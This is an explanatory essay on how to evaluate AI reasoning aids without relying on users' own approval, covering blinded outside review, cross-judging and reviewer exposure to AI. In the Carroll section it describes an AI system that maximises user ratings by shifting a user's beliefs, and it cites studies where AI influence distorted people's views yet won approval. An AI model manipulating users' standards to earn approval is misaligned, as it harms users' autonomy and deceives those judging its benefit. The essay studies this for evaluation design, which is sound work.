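# Independent Review of AI Reasoning Aids When the Reviewers Use Them Too

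## Why users' later approval is weak evidence for an AI aid

An AI reasoning aid is an AI system that people use to think a question through. It may raise objections, supply facts, suggest wording or argue the other side. Independent review means asking people other than the aid's users whether the users' reasoning or judgment improved. Below, "AI aid" means the system under evaluation, not the other AI systems that participants and reviewers may use in daily life.

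Suppose an organiser recruits 200 people and asks each to write a reasoned position on whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients to die. The organiser picks 100 at random, the aided group, and gives them an AI aid to discuss the question with. The other 100, the unaided group, write without it. A year later the organiser asks the aided group to look back, and most say their thinking improved.

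A good aid would produce this result, but a bad one could too. Discussion with the aid may have changed both a participant's position and the standard by which she judges positions. Suppose she starts with a short, firm argument from personal conviction. After some weeks with the aid, she writes a longer piece that lists considerations on each side and ends on a qualified view, and she has also come to believe that good moral writing looks like that. When she rereads her old draft a year later, she finds it naive. It may well have been, but she would judge it the same way if the aid had only given her a taste for a certain kind of essay. Self-ratification is approval of an aid's effects by standards that the aid helped to form.

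### When later gladness counts for something

Philosophers worked on this problem before AI aids existed. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where later approval seems a good guide. She is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, sees that tomorrow she will be glad to have worked, and concludes that she should work. She then describes a drug that warps perception, so that the person who takes it makes terrible choices and is happy with every one of them. Someone deciding whether to take the drug could also predict being glad later, but nobody would take it for that reason.

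The difference seems to lie in how well placed the later self is to judge. Harman states a principle that might explain the good cases. A person should prefer an outcome now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not then be in a "worse epistemic or evaluative position". In the running example, the organiser does not know whether that last condition holds. The study was meant to test whether the aid left people better or worse placed to judge, so nobody can assume the answer in order to trust the participants' verdict.

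Harman goes further and rejects the principle even for people who are thinking clearly. In one of her cases, a person who is content to be a bit lazy and to challenge authority can foresee that serving in the Army Reserves would make them tougher, more respectful of authority and fond of both traits. No drug or misleading evidence is involved, but she argues that the foreseen gladness is still not a good reason to enlist. People can reasonably prefer the traits that have shaped them even when having those traits is worse for them. An aided participant who has spent a year defending her new position to friends may be attached to it in the same way, without being confused.

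Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, extends the problem to choices that one person makes for another, which is closer to the position of someone who hands out an aid. In one of her cases, an old circus clown blesses his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard argues that people who reason this way consider the attitudes that follow from one course of action and ignore those that would have followed from the alternatives.

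The organiser should therefore ask the unaided group the same question. If 80 people in the aided group say their thinking on the subject improved over the year, and 75 in the unaided group say so too, most of the approval probably has little to do with the aid, since people tend to think well of their present opinions. If only 40 in the unaided group say so, the aid did cause some of the approval, but we still can't tell whether it improved people's thinking or changed the standard by which they judge it.

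### Why no pattern of approval can settle it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this difficulty mathematically. They treat a person as having a changing "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates events, and give each state its own scoring rule. In their toy example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he becomes one, he always wants to see them. No single policy is best by both scoring rules, a situation they call normatively ambiguous.

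Bob's approval can mislead because the first exposure changes the standard he rates by. He rates that exposure minus 100 by his original standard, but once converted, he rates every later one plus 100. A system that adds up his ratings as they arrive will therefore do best, over any run of more than two steps, by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for caution about treating Bob's first state as the real one and letting it decide. First, the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks welcome, since the altered state might belong to someone who has learned to notice his own fallacies. Corruption and education share the same formal pattern, in which the earlier self objects and the later self approves. Second, a person's starting standards can be bad. In their example of a therapy chatbot, a user named Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought,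 and a system that held to his initial preferences would keep encouraging them. So an organiser cannot avoid self-ratification simply by asking what participants would have thought of the result beforehand, because that question favours whatever they happened to believe on the first day.

Some evidence from real use suggests that users can approve of an AI's influence even when it isn't good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments, or act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received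 thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. These ratings cover single chats and come only from people who chose to give them, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would say a year later. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Even so, the finding is evidence against treating satisfaction as a measure of benefit.

### What approval is still worth

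None of this makes approval worthless, because real improvement would produce it too. How much it is worth depends on a comparison:

$$\text{odds of improvement after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{improved})}{P(\text{approves} \mid \text{not improved})}$$

Suppose that 90% of people whose thinking improved would report improvement, and that 30% of people whose thinking did not improve would report it too. Such a report is then three times as likely from someone who improved as from someone who did not, so it raises an observer's confidence that a given participant improved from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the aid also shifts users' standards in its own favour, so that 80% of the unimproved report improvement. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and a report raises the observer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Collecting a hundred reports would not solve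 the problem if the aid moved everyone's standard in the same direction, because the reports would share a cause and the observer could not count them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

Complaints are more informative than approval. With the same shifted standard, 10% of improved users and 20% of unimproved users would disapprove, so a single complaint halves the odds of improvement and lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 33%. Disapproval deserves attention when it comes from someone whose standards the aid has already shifted towards approval. Sharma and colleagues found such disapproval among users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

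The wording of the follow-up question also matters. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on testimony from people who have already been through a life-changing experience. Her main case is parenthood: a woman can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others report about the value of having one. She also considers the objection that parents are glad their children exist and may mistake this gladness for evidence about the choice. Participants who are asked "Are you glad you used the aid?" may make the same mistake. Asking them what was wrong with their earlier position is more useful, because an answer such as "I had misread the law" or "I had never considered patients who feel pressure from relatives" is a claim that other people can examine.

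### Two checks and the assumption behind them

This problem calls for two checks, both of which rely on other people to examine the work. In blinded outside review, judges who took no part in producing the essays assess them without knowing which came from the aided group. In cross-judging, the aided and unaided participants each judge essays from both groups. If the aided judges favour aided essays much more than the unaided judges do (the size of this difference is the interaction), the aid has probably changed its users' standards as well as their essays.

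Both checks avoid relying solely on the judgment of people the aid has influenced, and both assume that some of the judges formed their standards independently of it. This assumption must hold for the reviewers in outside review and for the unaided group in cross-judging.

A reviewer's judgment may not be independent of the aid even when everyone follows the study's rules. Exposure is a person's contact with the aid, with similar systems, or with text and norms that such systems have shaped. A reviewer who has never opened the aid may use a similar system every day to tidy up reports, and may have come to like the even-handed lists and qualified endings that both systems produce. Blinding hides where an essay came from, but she can still see and reward those features. Shared contamination is a shift in the judges' standards that comes from the same source as the work they judge. Where it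 is present, a panel may prefer the aided essays whether or not they are better reasoned, and the study will look like independent confirmation. Exposure does not always lead to contamination. Someone who uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets may judge moral essays exactly as before, and how far exposure should count against a judge is open to argument.

### Three things a reviewer may judge

The damage from shared contamination depends on what the reviewer is judging. In an essay on assisted dying, a reviewer can judge at least three things: the claims that can be checked, the quality of the reasoning or writing, and the values behind the conclusion.

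Checkable claims are the safest. If an essay states that a certain country requires two doctors to approve each request, the reviewer can read the statute. Even if the aid and the reviewer's own chatbot both gave the same wrong answer, the statute provides a standard of comparison that is independent of present-day reviewers' opinions. Contamination can still do harm, because a reviewer who shares the error may see no reason to look it up. An organiser can prevent most of this harm by requiring reviewers to check.

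Standards for good reasoning are partly a matter of convention. How much to reward balance, caution, brevity or a confident tone is mostly convention, and a tool that drafts much of what people read can change it. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether a writer answers an objection she raised, does not depend much on fashion. A single overall mark for quality combines both kinds of standard, so a rise in that mark is hard to interpret.

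There is nothing comparable to look up for questions of value. One participant gives most weight to the patient's own choice, another to protecting people who might feel like a burden. Suppose the aid nudges the second participant towards the first view, and similar systems have nudged the reviewer the same way. The reviewer will find the revised essay wiser, and nothing in the procedure will reveal that both of them moved. Some philosophers hold that there are facts about which view is right, but even then there is no agreed way to identify those facts without relying on human moral judgment, which is what is in doubt.

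Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework, which treats inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically the person's own, and actions at odds with the person's values as three separate harms. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A survey of the site would expose the error if an AI assistant led this person to think the forest is degraded scrubland, but it would not help if the assistant led them to rank economic need above a forest they know to be important. The framework's test for values is whether a judgment is true to the individual. That is sensible for studying users but gives an outside reviewer little to work with, since a reviewer cannot tell from an essay whether its author came by a conviction authentically.

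The organiser should therefore collect separate scores for the three. A favourable verdict on the facts can stand even if the panel members have been heavily exposed to the aid, but their verdict on values may reflect little more than the aid's influence on them.

### How many people already use these systems

A few years ago an organiser could have assumed that reviewers recruited from the general public were independent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, roughly one person in seven worldwide if each user is a different person. CTV News reported a figure of 900 million for late February. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two companies' totals cover different periods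 and surely overlap, so they should not be added together.

These counts leave out people who read AI text without opening a chatbot. AI Mode, the version of Google Search that answers in generated prose, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The counts also don't show how heavily people use the systems, since a weekly user may have asked for only one recipe. But use seems to grow over time. Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of individual subscribers and free users in which daily messages were about 50% higher six months after signup than in the first month, and people had by then tried about twice as many kinds of task.

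Use is also concentrated, which matters more for shared contamination than the total amount of use. If people spread their questions over hundreds of unrelated systems, the influences might partly cancel out. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so the exact shares are uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, two companies' systems handle most of these prompts, and an aid built on either company's models has a good chance of being reviewed by people who already use related models.

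If half of the people an organiser could recruit use one of these systems regularly, six reviewers picked at random have about a 1 in 64 chance of including no regular user. Half is probably too low for educated professionals, the people most likely to serve as reviewers. The delay in the running example makes the problem worse, because more people start using these systems while the organiser waits. Gemini's monthly users grew by 54% in the year to October 2026, so a panel recruited at the end of such a year would probably be more exposed than one recruited at the start.

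## Running a blinded outside review

Few reviewers will have had no contact with AI systems, but an organiser can still try to stop them from marking an essay up or down because of what they think produced it. The order of the review's steps matters, because some work only if they come before anyone has read the essays or learned their origin.

### Setting up the review

The organiser writes down the criteria before reading the essays. For the essays on assisted dying, these might be how many factual claims fail a check against the statute, whether the writer answers the objections she raises, and, scored separately, how well she weighs a patient's choice against the pressure a patient may feel. An organiser who reads the essays first may admire something the aid encourages, such as a long list of considerations, and add it to the score sheet. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews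 Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, guarded against this when they compared human and AI reviews of 124 draft papers. An AI judge decided from each paper alone which topics a review should cover, and the researchers locked that list before the judge compared the reviews. This is easier with a set essay question, since the organiser can take every criterion from the question.

The reviewers need to know enough to apply the criteria, so this panel might include a lawyer and a palliative care nurse. The organiser should record which AI systems each reviewer uses, how often, and whether they write with them, because the later test of blinding depends on it. Reviewers should also agree not to consult an AI system while judging, though some will anyway. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a total ban on language models (the systems behind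 chatbots) admitted to using one (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

Someone who will not be judging then removes anything that reveals an essay's origin, such as names, file details, bold type or stray lines of chat, without changing its argument. Each reviewer gets a mix of aided and unaided essays in a new random order, so that tiredness does not put one group at a disadvantage. Several reviewers should read each essay, since a single score reflects the reviewer's taste as well as the essay. The studies described below used three to ten. The instructions should not mention AI, or reviewers will start looking for it.

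The organiser collects all the scores before explaining that some writers had an AI aid. Each reviewer then guesses which essays were theirs, says how sure she is, and gives a reason. Asking her after each essay would influence her scores for the later ones.

Finally, the organiser compares the reviewers' judgments with the participants' own approval. This works best when both have answered the same question, because then nobody has to make a judgment of taste. For example, each participant could state, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly she favours changing the law and how sure she is. The reviewers would then estimate both numbers from her essay. If the estimates are further off for aided essays than for unaided ones, the aided writers have approved text that misrepresents them.

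NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, built a similar comparison into its 2026 reviewing. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a consenting reviewer to work alone, to consult a language model freely, or to consult it with structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a batch of papers, then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers also log every exchange with the model, which should let them connect a good or bad review to what the aid contributed. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Area chairs are probably among the heaviest users of such models, so even if they clearly prefer the reviews from one condition, the reason may be that they share the aid's standards.

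### What outsiders saw in text that writers had approved

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest example of outside review catching something that users had endorsed. The researchers preregistered all five of their studies, filing their plans before collecting the data.

In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK each gave their opinions on three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, the writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed her reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph from either her rating, her bullet points or her full paragraph. The researchers asked her to edit the AI's version until it reflected her opinion, and then choose which of the two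 she would use to explain her view to someone.

Writers edited the AI text in only 23% of cases, mostly lightly, and strictly preferred it to their own paragraph in 63%. In just over half of the cases where they preferred it, they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than their own words did. Saving effort cannot explain much of this preference, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

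A separate group of 10,017 readers then judged both kinds of paragraph on 29 attributes, from the writer's confidence to her likely income. About ten readers judged each paragraph, and nobody told them that AI might be involved. For the main comparison, the researchers left out cases where the writer had strictly preferred her own version, so the results concern text that people might have sent. On 100-point scales, readers rated the same writers 4.5 points more politically extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they saw the AI-assisted paragraph. They also rated the AI-assisted text 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

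Writers welcomed some of these changes and disliked others. Asked how acceptable various effects of AI assistance would be, they rated seeming clearer at 81 out of 100 on average and seeming more extreme at 35. They had approved text that seemed more extreme, though most of them said they did not want that effect.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the earlier writers had simply not noticed the AI's influence. They recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. An organiser who warns participants about the aid's influence, and then relies on their approval, is probably no better off than one who gives no warning.

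Instructing the AI model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then generated several drafts and used models trained on the earlier ratings to pick the one whose apparent stance came closest to that predicted for the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of writers who strictly preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%, probably because the selected drafts also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the ordinary AI drafts did. An organiser who chose between these two aids by user approval would have picked the one that misrepresented people more.

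Blinded outsiders can therefore detect changes that users have endorsed. For political stance, Röttger and colleagues also compared the readers' impressions with the writers' ratings of themselves on some of the same questions. They found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

The readers' judgment that AI-assisted paragraphs were more informative had no such check. The paragraphs may have been more informative, or the readers may have rewarded polish. Two further studies give some reason to worry. In one, 802 readers decided how much of a 20-pence stake to entrust to a paragraph's author, and AI-assisted authors received about 1.6 pence more. In the other, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive. Both advantages were largest for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where AI had changed little, the advantage in trust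 was small and the one in persuasion disappeared. The AI's style influenced these readers even though blinding kept them from knowing about the AI.

All of this evidence comes from short political paragraphs written with little at stake, using models from 2025. People might edit more carefully before signing a letter to their employer. The running example also differs in that its participants discuss the question with the aid and then write for themselves, which probably leaves less trace of the aid in the text.

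### Why reviewers should not know the origin

If reviewers know which essays came from the aided group, they may react to the label. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how much a label alone can affect readers' judgments. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, they had GPT-4 write a competing version, then asked 556 people which of the two versions better matched the style.

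Without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. With correct labels, they chose it 47.8% of the time. A third group saw the labels swapped, so that the AI version appeared under Queneau's name, and chose it 61.5% of the time. The passages were identical, so the gap of nearly 14 percentage points between correct and swapped labels comes from what people believed about the author. Queneau's fame could explain part of the gap, though plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect in follow-up tests on AI judges. Haverals and Martin also cite earlier experiments in which people thought less of identical articles, pictures and music when they were labeled as machine-made.

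If the panel could see the labels, it would probably mark down the aided essays, which could make a useful aid look worthless. In other settings, a panel that expects great things from AI might mark such essays up.

Clear rules seem to offer some protection against label bias. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Only 12 of 31 people chose it when it was labeled correctly, and 6 of 33 chose it when it was labeled as human. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier advice to have reviewers check claims wherever they can.

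Using AI models as judges may not avoid the problem. Haverals and Martin tested 13 of them on the same task and found a gap of 34 points between correct and swapped labels, about two and a half times the human gap. In a larger experiment, they compared the reasons each model gave for the same pair of texts under correct and swapped labels. When a model appealed to rule-following both times, it used that argument to favour opposite texts in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. These were older models, and their stated reasons may not reveal how they reached a choice. Still, a judge who can pick a criterion after learning a text's origin can justify almost any preference, which is another reason to fix the criteria first.

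### How the choice of reviewer can reverse the verdict

Two panels can also disagree when both are blind. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages, and no writer judged their own work.

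The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The general readers leaned towards the AI, choosing its passages as better written 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. An organiser who had recruited only one of these panels would have reported a clear finding without knowing that the other panel would contradict it.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, and the trained readers switched to preferring the AI passages. They chose the AI passage for quality an estimated 58% of the time, and general readers chose it an estimated 70% of the time. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the original AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose an original AI passage if the detector gave it a higher score for being AI-written, but the score was only weakly related to general readers' choices.

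Trained readers may have marked down the AI passages because they recognised them as AI, or because they disliked clichés, which also make AI writing easier to detect. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that features of style, mainly the density of clichés, account for about 16% of the link between detectability and dislike in the original passages, which leaves most of it unexplained. A reviewer who marks down an essay for empty phrases is doing her job, even if she can also tell from them where the essay came from.

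*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion analysis with fewer lay judges, looks at the reasons people gave. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while trained judges quoted particular lines and discussed voice, imagery and what a character's behaviour revealed. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long sentences. Reviewers of moral essays could divide similarly, with general readers rewarding smoothness and philosophers rewarding an argument that is correct but hard to follow. The organiser should therefore decide in advance whose judgment the review should represent, or recruit both kinds of reviewer and report their judgments separately.

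The two kinds of reader also differ in how many of them a review needs. If $r$ is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the average of $k$ reviewers has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where 1 would mean that a second panel of the same kind would give exactly the same ranking. In the original comparison, agreement on quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taking these figures as rough values for $r$, three trained readers give a reliability of about 0.68, and it would take about 24 general readers to match them. Reliability is not accuracy, though. Trained readers may agree because the same few programmes taught them the same taste.

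A majority vote can make a panel look more decided than its members are. If three reviewers each independently favour human work 74% of the time, their majority will favour it about 83% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that trained judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the original pairs, counting the majority of three judges for each pair. Averaging the reviewers' scores avoids this exaggeration.

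A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they or other judges had preferred the AI passage. Several began to question their criteria. One had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen what was easy over what was distinctive. Some lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some came to believe that its value lay in the process and intention behind it, and that an AI could not compete on those.

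These writers may have learned something about their own judgment, or they may have changed the standard so that human work would still come out ahead. Nobody can tell which from the interviews. Revised criteria like these have much the same weakness as a user's later approval, because the work under review helped to form them. An organiser should therefore treat the scores and reasons given before the reveal as final, and record any second thoughts separately.

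### When reviewers can tell anyway

Removing names and labels does not help much if reviewers can recognise the aid's influence in the prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to read nonfiction articles, half human-written and half AI-written, and say which were which. Four of the readers did not use language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing at random. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

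Five other readers, who frequently used AI for writing tasks, identified 93% of the AI texts among the same articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. Across 300 articles in five experiments, their majority vote was wrong once. Neither paraphrasing the AI articles nor instructing the model to write more like a human fooled the majority. The readers relied most on words that AI uses often, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", then on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

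Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues found them by looking for others like one early reader who had done almost perfectly. One of the five later missed every article from a newer model that was instructed to sound human. Still, there is some sign that people outside the study have the same skill. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines 58 reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, that authors had accused of being AI-written. It reports that an AI detector classed 86% of them as fully AI-generated and only 3% as fully human. These figures cover only reviews that authors found suspicious, so they can't show how many AI reviews authors missed.

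In a larger experiment, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one human and one AI. People who got no feedback picked the human passage 55% of the time, and those who learned the answer after each pair averaged 65%. How often someone used AI did not predict accuracy in either group. The passages were about 100 words each and in a different language, which may explain some of the contrast with Russell and colleagues. The two studies also measured different things. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for recipes may not learn what its essays look like, while someone who edits AI drafts for a living sees the same phrases hundreds of times.

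If the finding about frequent AI writers holds up, the easiest reviewers to blind are people who rarely write with AI, and they are becoming hard to find, especially among those who write for a living. Frequent users can more often tell which essays involved AI, and they are also the most likely to have absorbed the aid's standards. A reviewer might take marks off an essay because she recognises the AI in it, but also add marks because she has come to like essays of that kind. If these effects cancel, the panel will find no difference between the groups, and the organiser may wrongly conclude that the aid did nothing.

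Fully AI-written articles are the worst case for blinding. The participants in the running example write their own essays after discussing the question, so fewer of the words the aid tends to use should survive. The reviewers' guesses are needed to measure how much they can still detect.

### Testing the blinding

Suppose six reviewers each read 40 essays, 20 from each group, and guess which are aided. Four rarely write with AI and two often do. The numbers below are invented, but they assume the reviewers guess about as well as the two kinds of reader in the experiment by Russell and colleagues.

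| Reviewers | Aided essays guessed "aided" | Unaided essays guessed "aided" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely write with AI | 45 of 80 (56%) | 42 of 80 (53%) | 4 points |
| Two who often write with AI | 37 of 40 (93%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 88 points |
| Whole panel | 82 of 120 (68%) | 44 of 120 (37%) | 32 points |

A difference of zero means the guesses carry no information about origin, and 100 means reviewers always guess correctly. Blinding worked fairly well for four reviewers and failed badly for two, but the overall figure of 32 makes it look as if blinding partly failed for everyone. The organiser should therefore calculate the difference for each reviewer, or at least for groups with similar exposure.

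Small panels can also pass this test too easily. The four-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true difference could be close to 20. For a single reviewer with 40 essays, the margin is about 31 points. Even these margins are too narrow, because they are calculated as if one person's 40 guesses were unrelated.

Failed blinding damages a review only if it changes the scores. Suppose the aid does help, so that every reviewer would give an aided essay 7 out of 10 for reasoning and an unaided one 6.5, but every reviewer also takes off a full point when she believes an essay is aided. The four reviewers who can hardly tell the difference penalize both groups almost equally. They give averages of 6.44 for aided essays and 5.98 for unaided ones, so they still find nearly the full benefit. The two who can tell give averages of 6.08 and 6.45 and conclude that the aid made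 the essays worse, although they differ from the other four only in how well they can spot the aid.

In this example, the organiser could recover the true benefit by comparing essays that received the same guess. Among essays that reviewers guessed were aided, those that were aided score 6 and the others 5.5. But this works only because I assumed that suspicion lowers the score. In a real review, a low score may also cause the suspicion. Milička and colleagues found that people without feedback tended to think the easier passage to read was the human one. If a reviewer guesses "aided" because she found an essay tedious, her guess partly reflects her opinion of its quality, and adjusting for it would distort the comparison.

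Reviewers can also beat chance without any leak. If the aid improves essays and reviewers expect it to, they will guess correctly by assuming that the better essays were aided. The reasons they give help to separate these cases. "It used 'crucial' three times" suggests that the reviewer recognised the aid's style, while "it answered the objection about family pressure" suggests that the reviewer inferred its use from the essay's quality. Better still, the organiser can show a separate panel a few essays labelled "aided" or "unaided" by coin toss, much as Haverals and Martin swapped their labels, and explain the deception afterwards. This measures how much reviewers' beliefs about an essay's origin change their scores, without affecting the main panel.

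### Hiding the origin more thoroughly

If the reviewers' guesses show that they can tell which essays involved AI, one remedy is to reduce each essay to its argument. An assistant lists the conclusion, the reasons for it, the facts it relies on, and each objection with the writer's reply. For an essay supporting an assisted dying law, the list might include the reason that dying patients can judge their own interests, the objection that relatives may press them to end their lives, and the reply that a waiting period and a private interview would reduce that risk. Reviewers then never see the vocabulary or layout that makes AI prose recognisable.

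This suits questions such as whether the conclusion follows or whether the writer has answered an objection. It works poorly for judging clarity, and it can remove the qualifications from a careful claim. An assistant may also repair a gap in the argument without noticing, so two people should reduce each essay separately and compare their lists. Some clues will still survive. If the aid suggests the same three objections to everybody, a reviewer whose own chatbot suggests them may recognise them. A simple test is to give the reduced versions to a few people who often write with AI and ask them to guess. If their difference falls from 88 points to around 10, most of the clues were in the prose.

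The other remedy is to keep the essays whole and rewrite both sets in a single style. Rewriting only the aided set probably won't work, because people who often write with AI were good at spotting AI-written articles even after paraphrasing. A human editor could rewrite both sets, but 200 essays would take weeks, and an editor who uses AI heavily might introduce AI writing habits. Having an AI model rewrite everything would be faster.

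That shortcut adds some of the contamination that the review is meant to keep out. Röttger and colleagues found that AI changed readers' impressions of a writer even when it started from her own full paragraph. Across twenty 100-point scales, impressions shifted by an average of 4.8 points when the AI was told to "rewrite" the paragraph, 6.0 when it was told to "improve" it, and 10.5 when it had only her rating to work from. Rewriting therefore has perhaps half the effect of letting the AI write the paragraph from scratch, so the rewritten essays could no longer be treated as unaided.

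The effect would also be uneven. In the same study, AI assistance raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for writers who had seemed unsure and by fewer than 3 for those who had already seemed confident. If the aid has already made its users' essays sound confident, rewriting will change them little but change the hesitant unaided essays a lot. Reviewers would then see a smaller difference between the two groups than really exists, and both groups' essays would be in a style that exposed reviewers may have come to prefer.

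AI rewriting is safer as a side experiment. King and Worthington kept the human reviews as written in their main comparison, and separately rewrote them in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge was just favouring that style. The organiser of an essay study could give the original essays to one panel and the rewritten ones to another. If the aided group leads by a point on the original essays but has no lead on the rewritten ones, its advantage was probably in the style, unless the rewriting also fixed flaws in the unaided writers' arguments. Comparing a sample of the rewritten essays with the originals line by line would show whether it had.

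## Having aided and unaided groups judge each other's work

In cross-judging, every participant scores a mix of essays from both groups without knowing which group wrote each one. Because the aid's users are among the judges, the organiser can check whether the aid changed their own idea of a good essay. An outside panel can only show how other people receive the aided essays.

### The two-by-two comparison

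Two kinds of essay and two kinds of judge give four average scores. Suppose the organiser asks for a mark out of 10 for reasoning and gets these invented results:

| Judges | Aided essays | Unaided essays | Preference for aided essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Unaided | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Both groups | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.9 |

The difference between the two kinds of work is in the bottom row: aided essays score 0.9 higher. To compare the two kinds of judge, the organiser averages across each row. Aided judges give 6.5 and unaided judges 6.2, so aided judges are 0.3 more generous. The interaction compares the two groups' preferences:

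$$I = (Y_{aa} - Y_{au}) - (Y_{ua} - Y_{uu}) = 1.4 - 0.4 = 1.0$$

Here $Y$ is an average score. The first letter stands for the judges and the second for the essays, with $a$ for aided and $u$ for unaided. An organiser who asked only the aided group would have reported a 1.4-point advantage, of which self-ratification could account for up to 1.0 point.

If aided judges are more generous to all work, the interaction does not change. For example, if they added a point to every score, 7.2 and 5.8 would both rise by one and the gap between them would stay the same. ICML's *LLM Policy* says the conference may randomly assign some reviewers to a ban on language models or to limited use of them, partly so that its organisers can compare the two groups' scores and compensate for systematic differences. For the same reason, subtracting a constant from the more generous group's scores would correct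 for general leniency but not for any extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers.

### What each pattern suggests

Simpler invented scores make the main possibilities easier to see:

| Pattern | Aided judges' scores (aided, unaided essays) | Unaided judges' scores (aided, unaided essays) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group prefers its own work | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | 2 |
| Both groups prefer aided work | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 0 |
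| Both groups prefer unaided work | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 0 |
| Aided judges are more lenient | 7, 7 | 6, 6 | 0 |

When each group prefers its own work, both kinds of essay average 6.5, so an organiser who pooled the judges would find no difference. The most likely explanation for these preferences is that the aid changed its users' standards. Another possibility is that the aid moved its users towards supporting a change in the law, and that judges give higher marks to conclusions they share. The organiser can test this by comparing only essays that reach the same conclusion. Aided judges may also give credit for objections that are familiar because the aid suggested them.

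If both groups prefer aided work, the result supports the aid, because people who never used it agree with people who did. The evidence is much weaker if the unaided judges picked up the same standards elsewhere, since the two groups may then agree because they share a bias.

If both groups prefer the unaided work, that is stronger evidence against the aid than if only the unaided group did. Aided judges would be expected to favor aided work, because the aid may have shaped their taste. Their verdict against it therefore deserves extra weight, as a user's complaint about the aid would.

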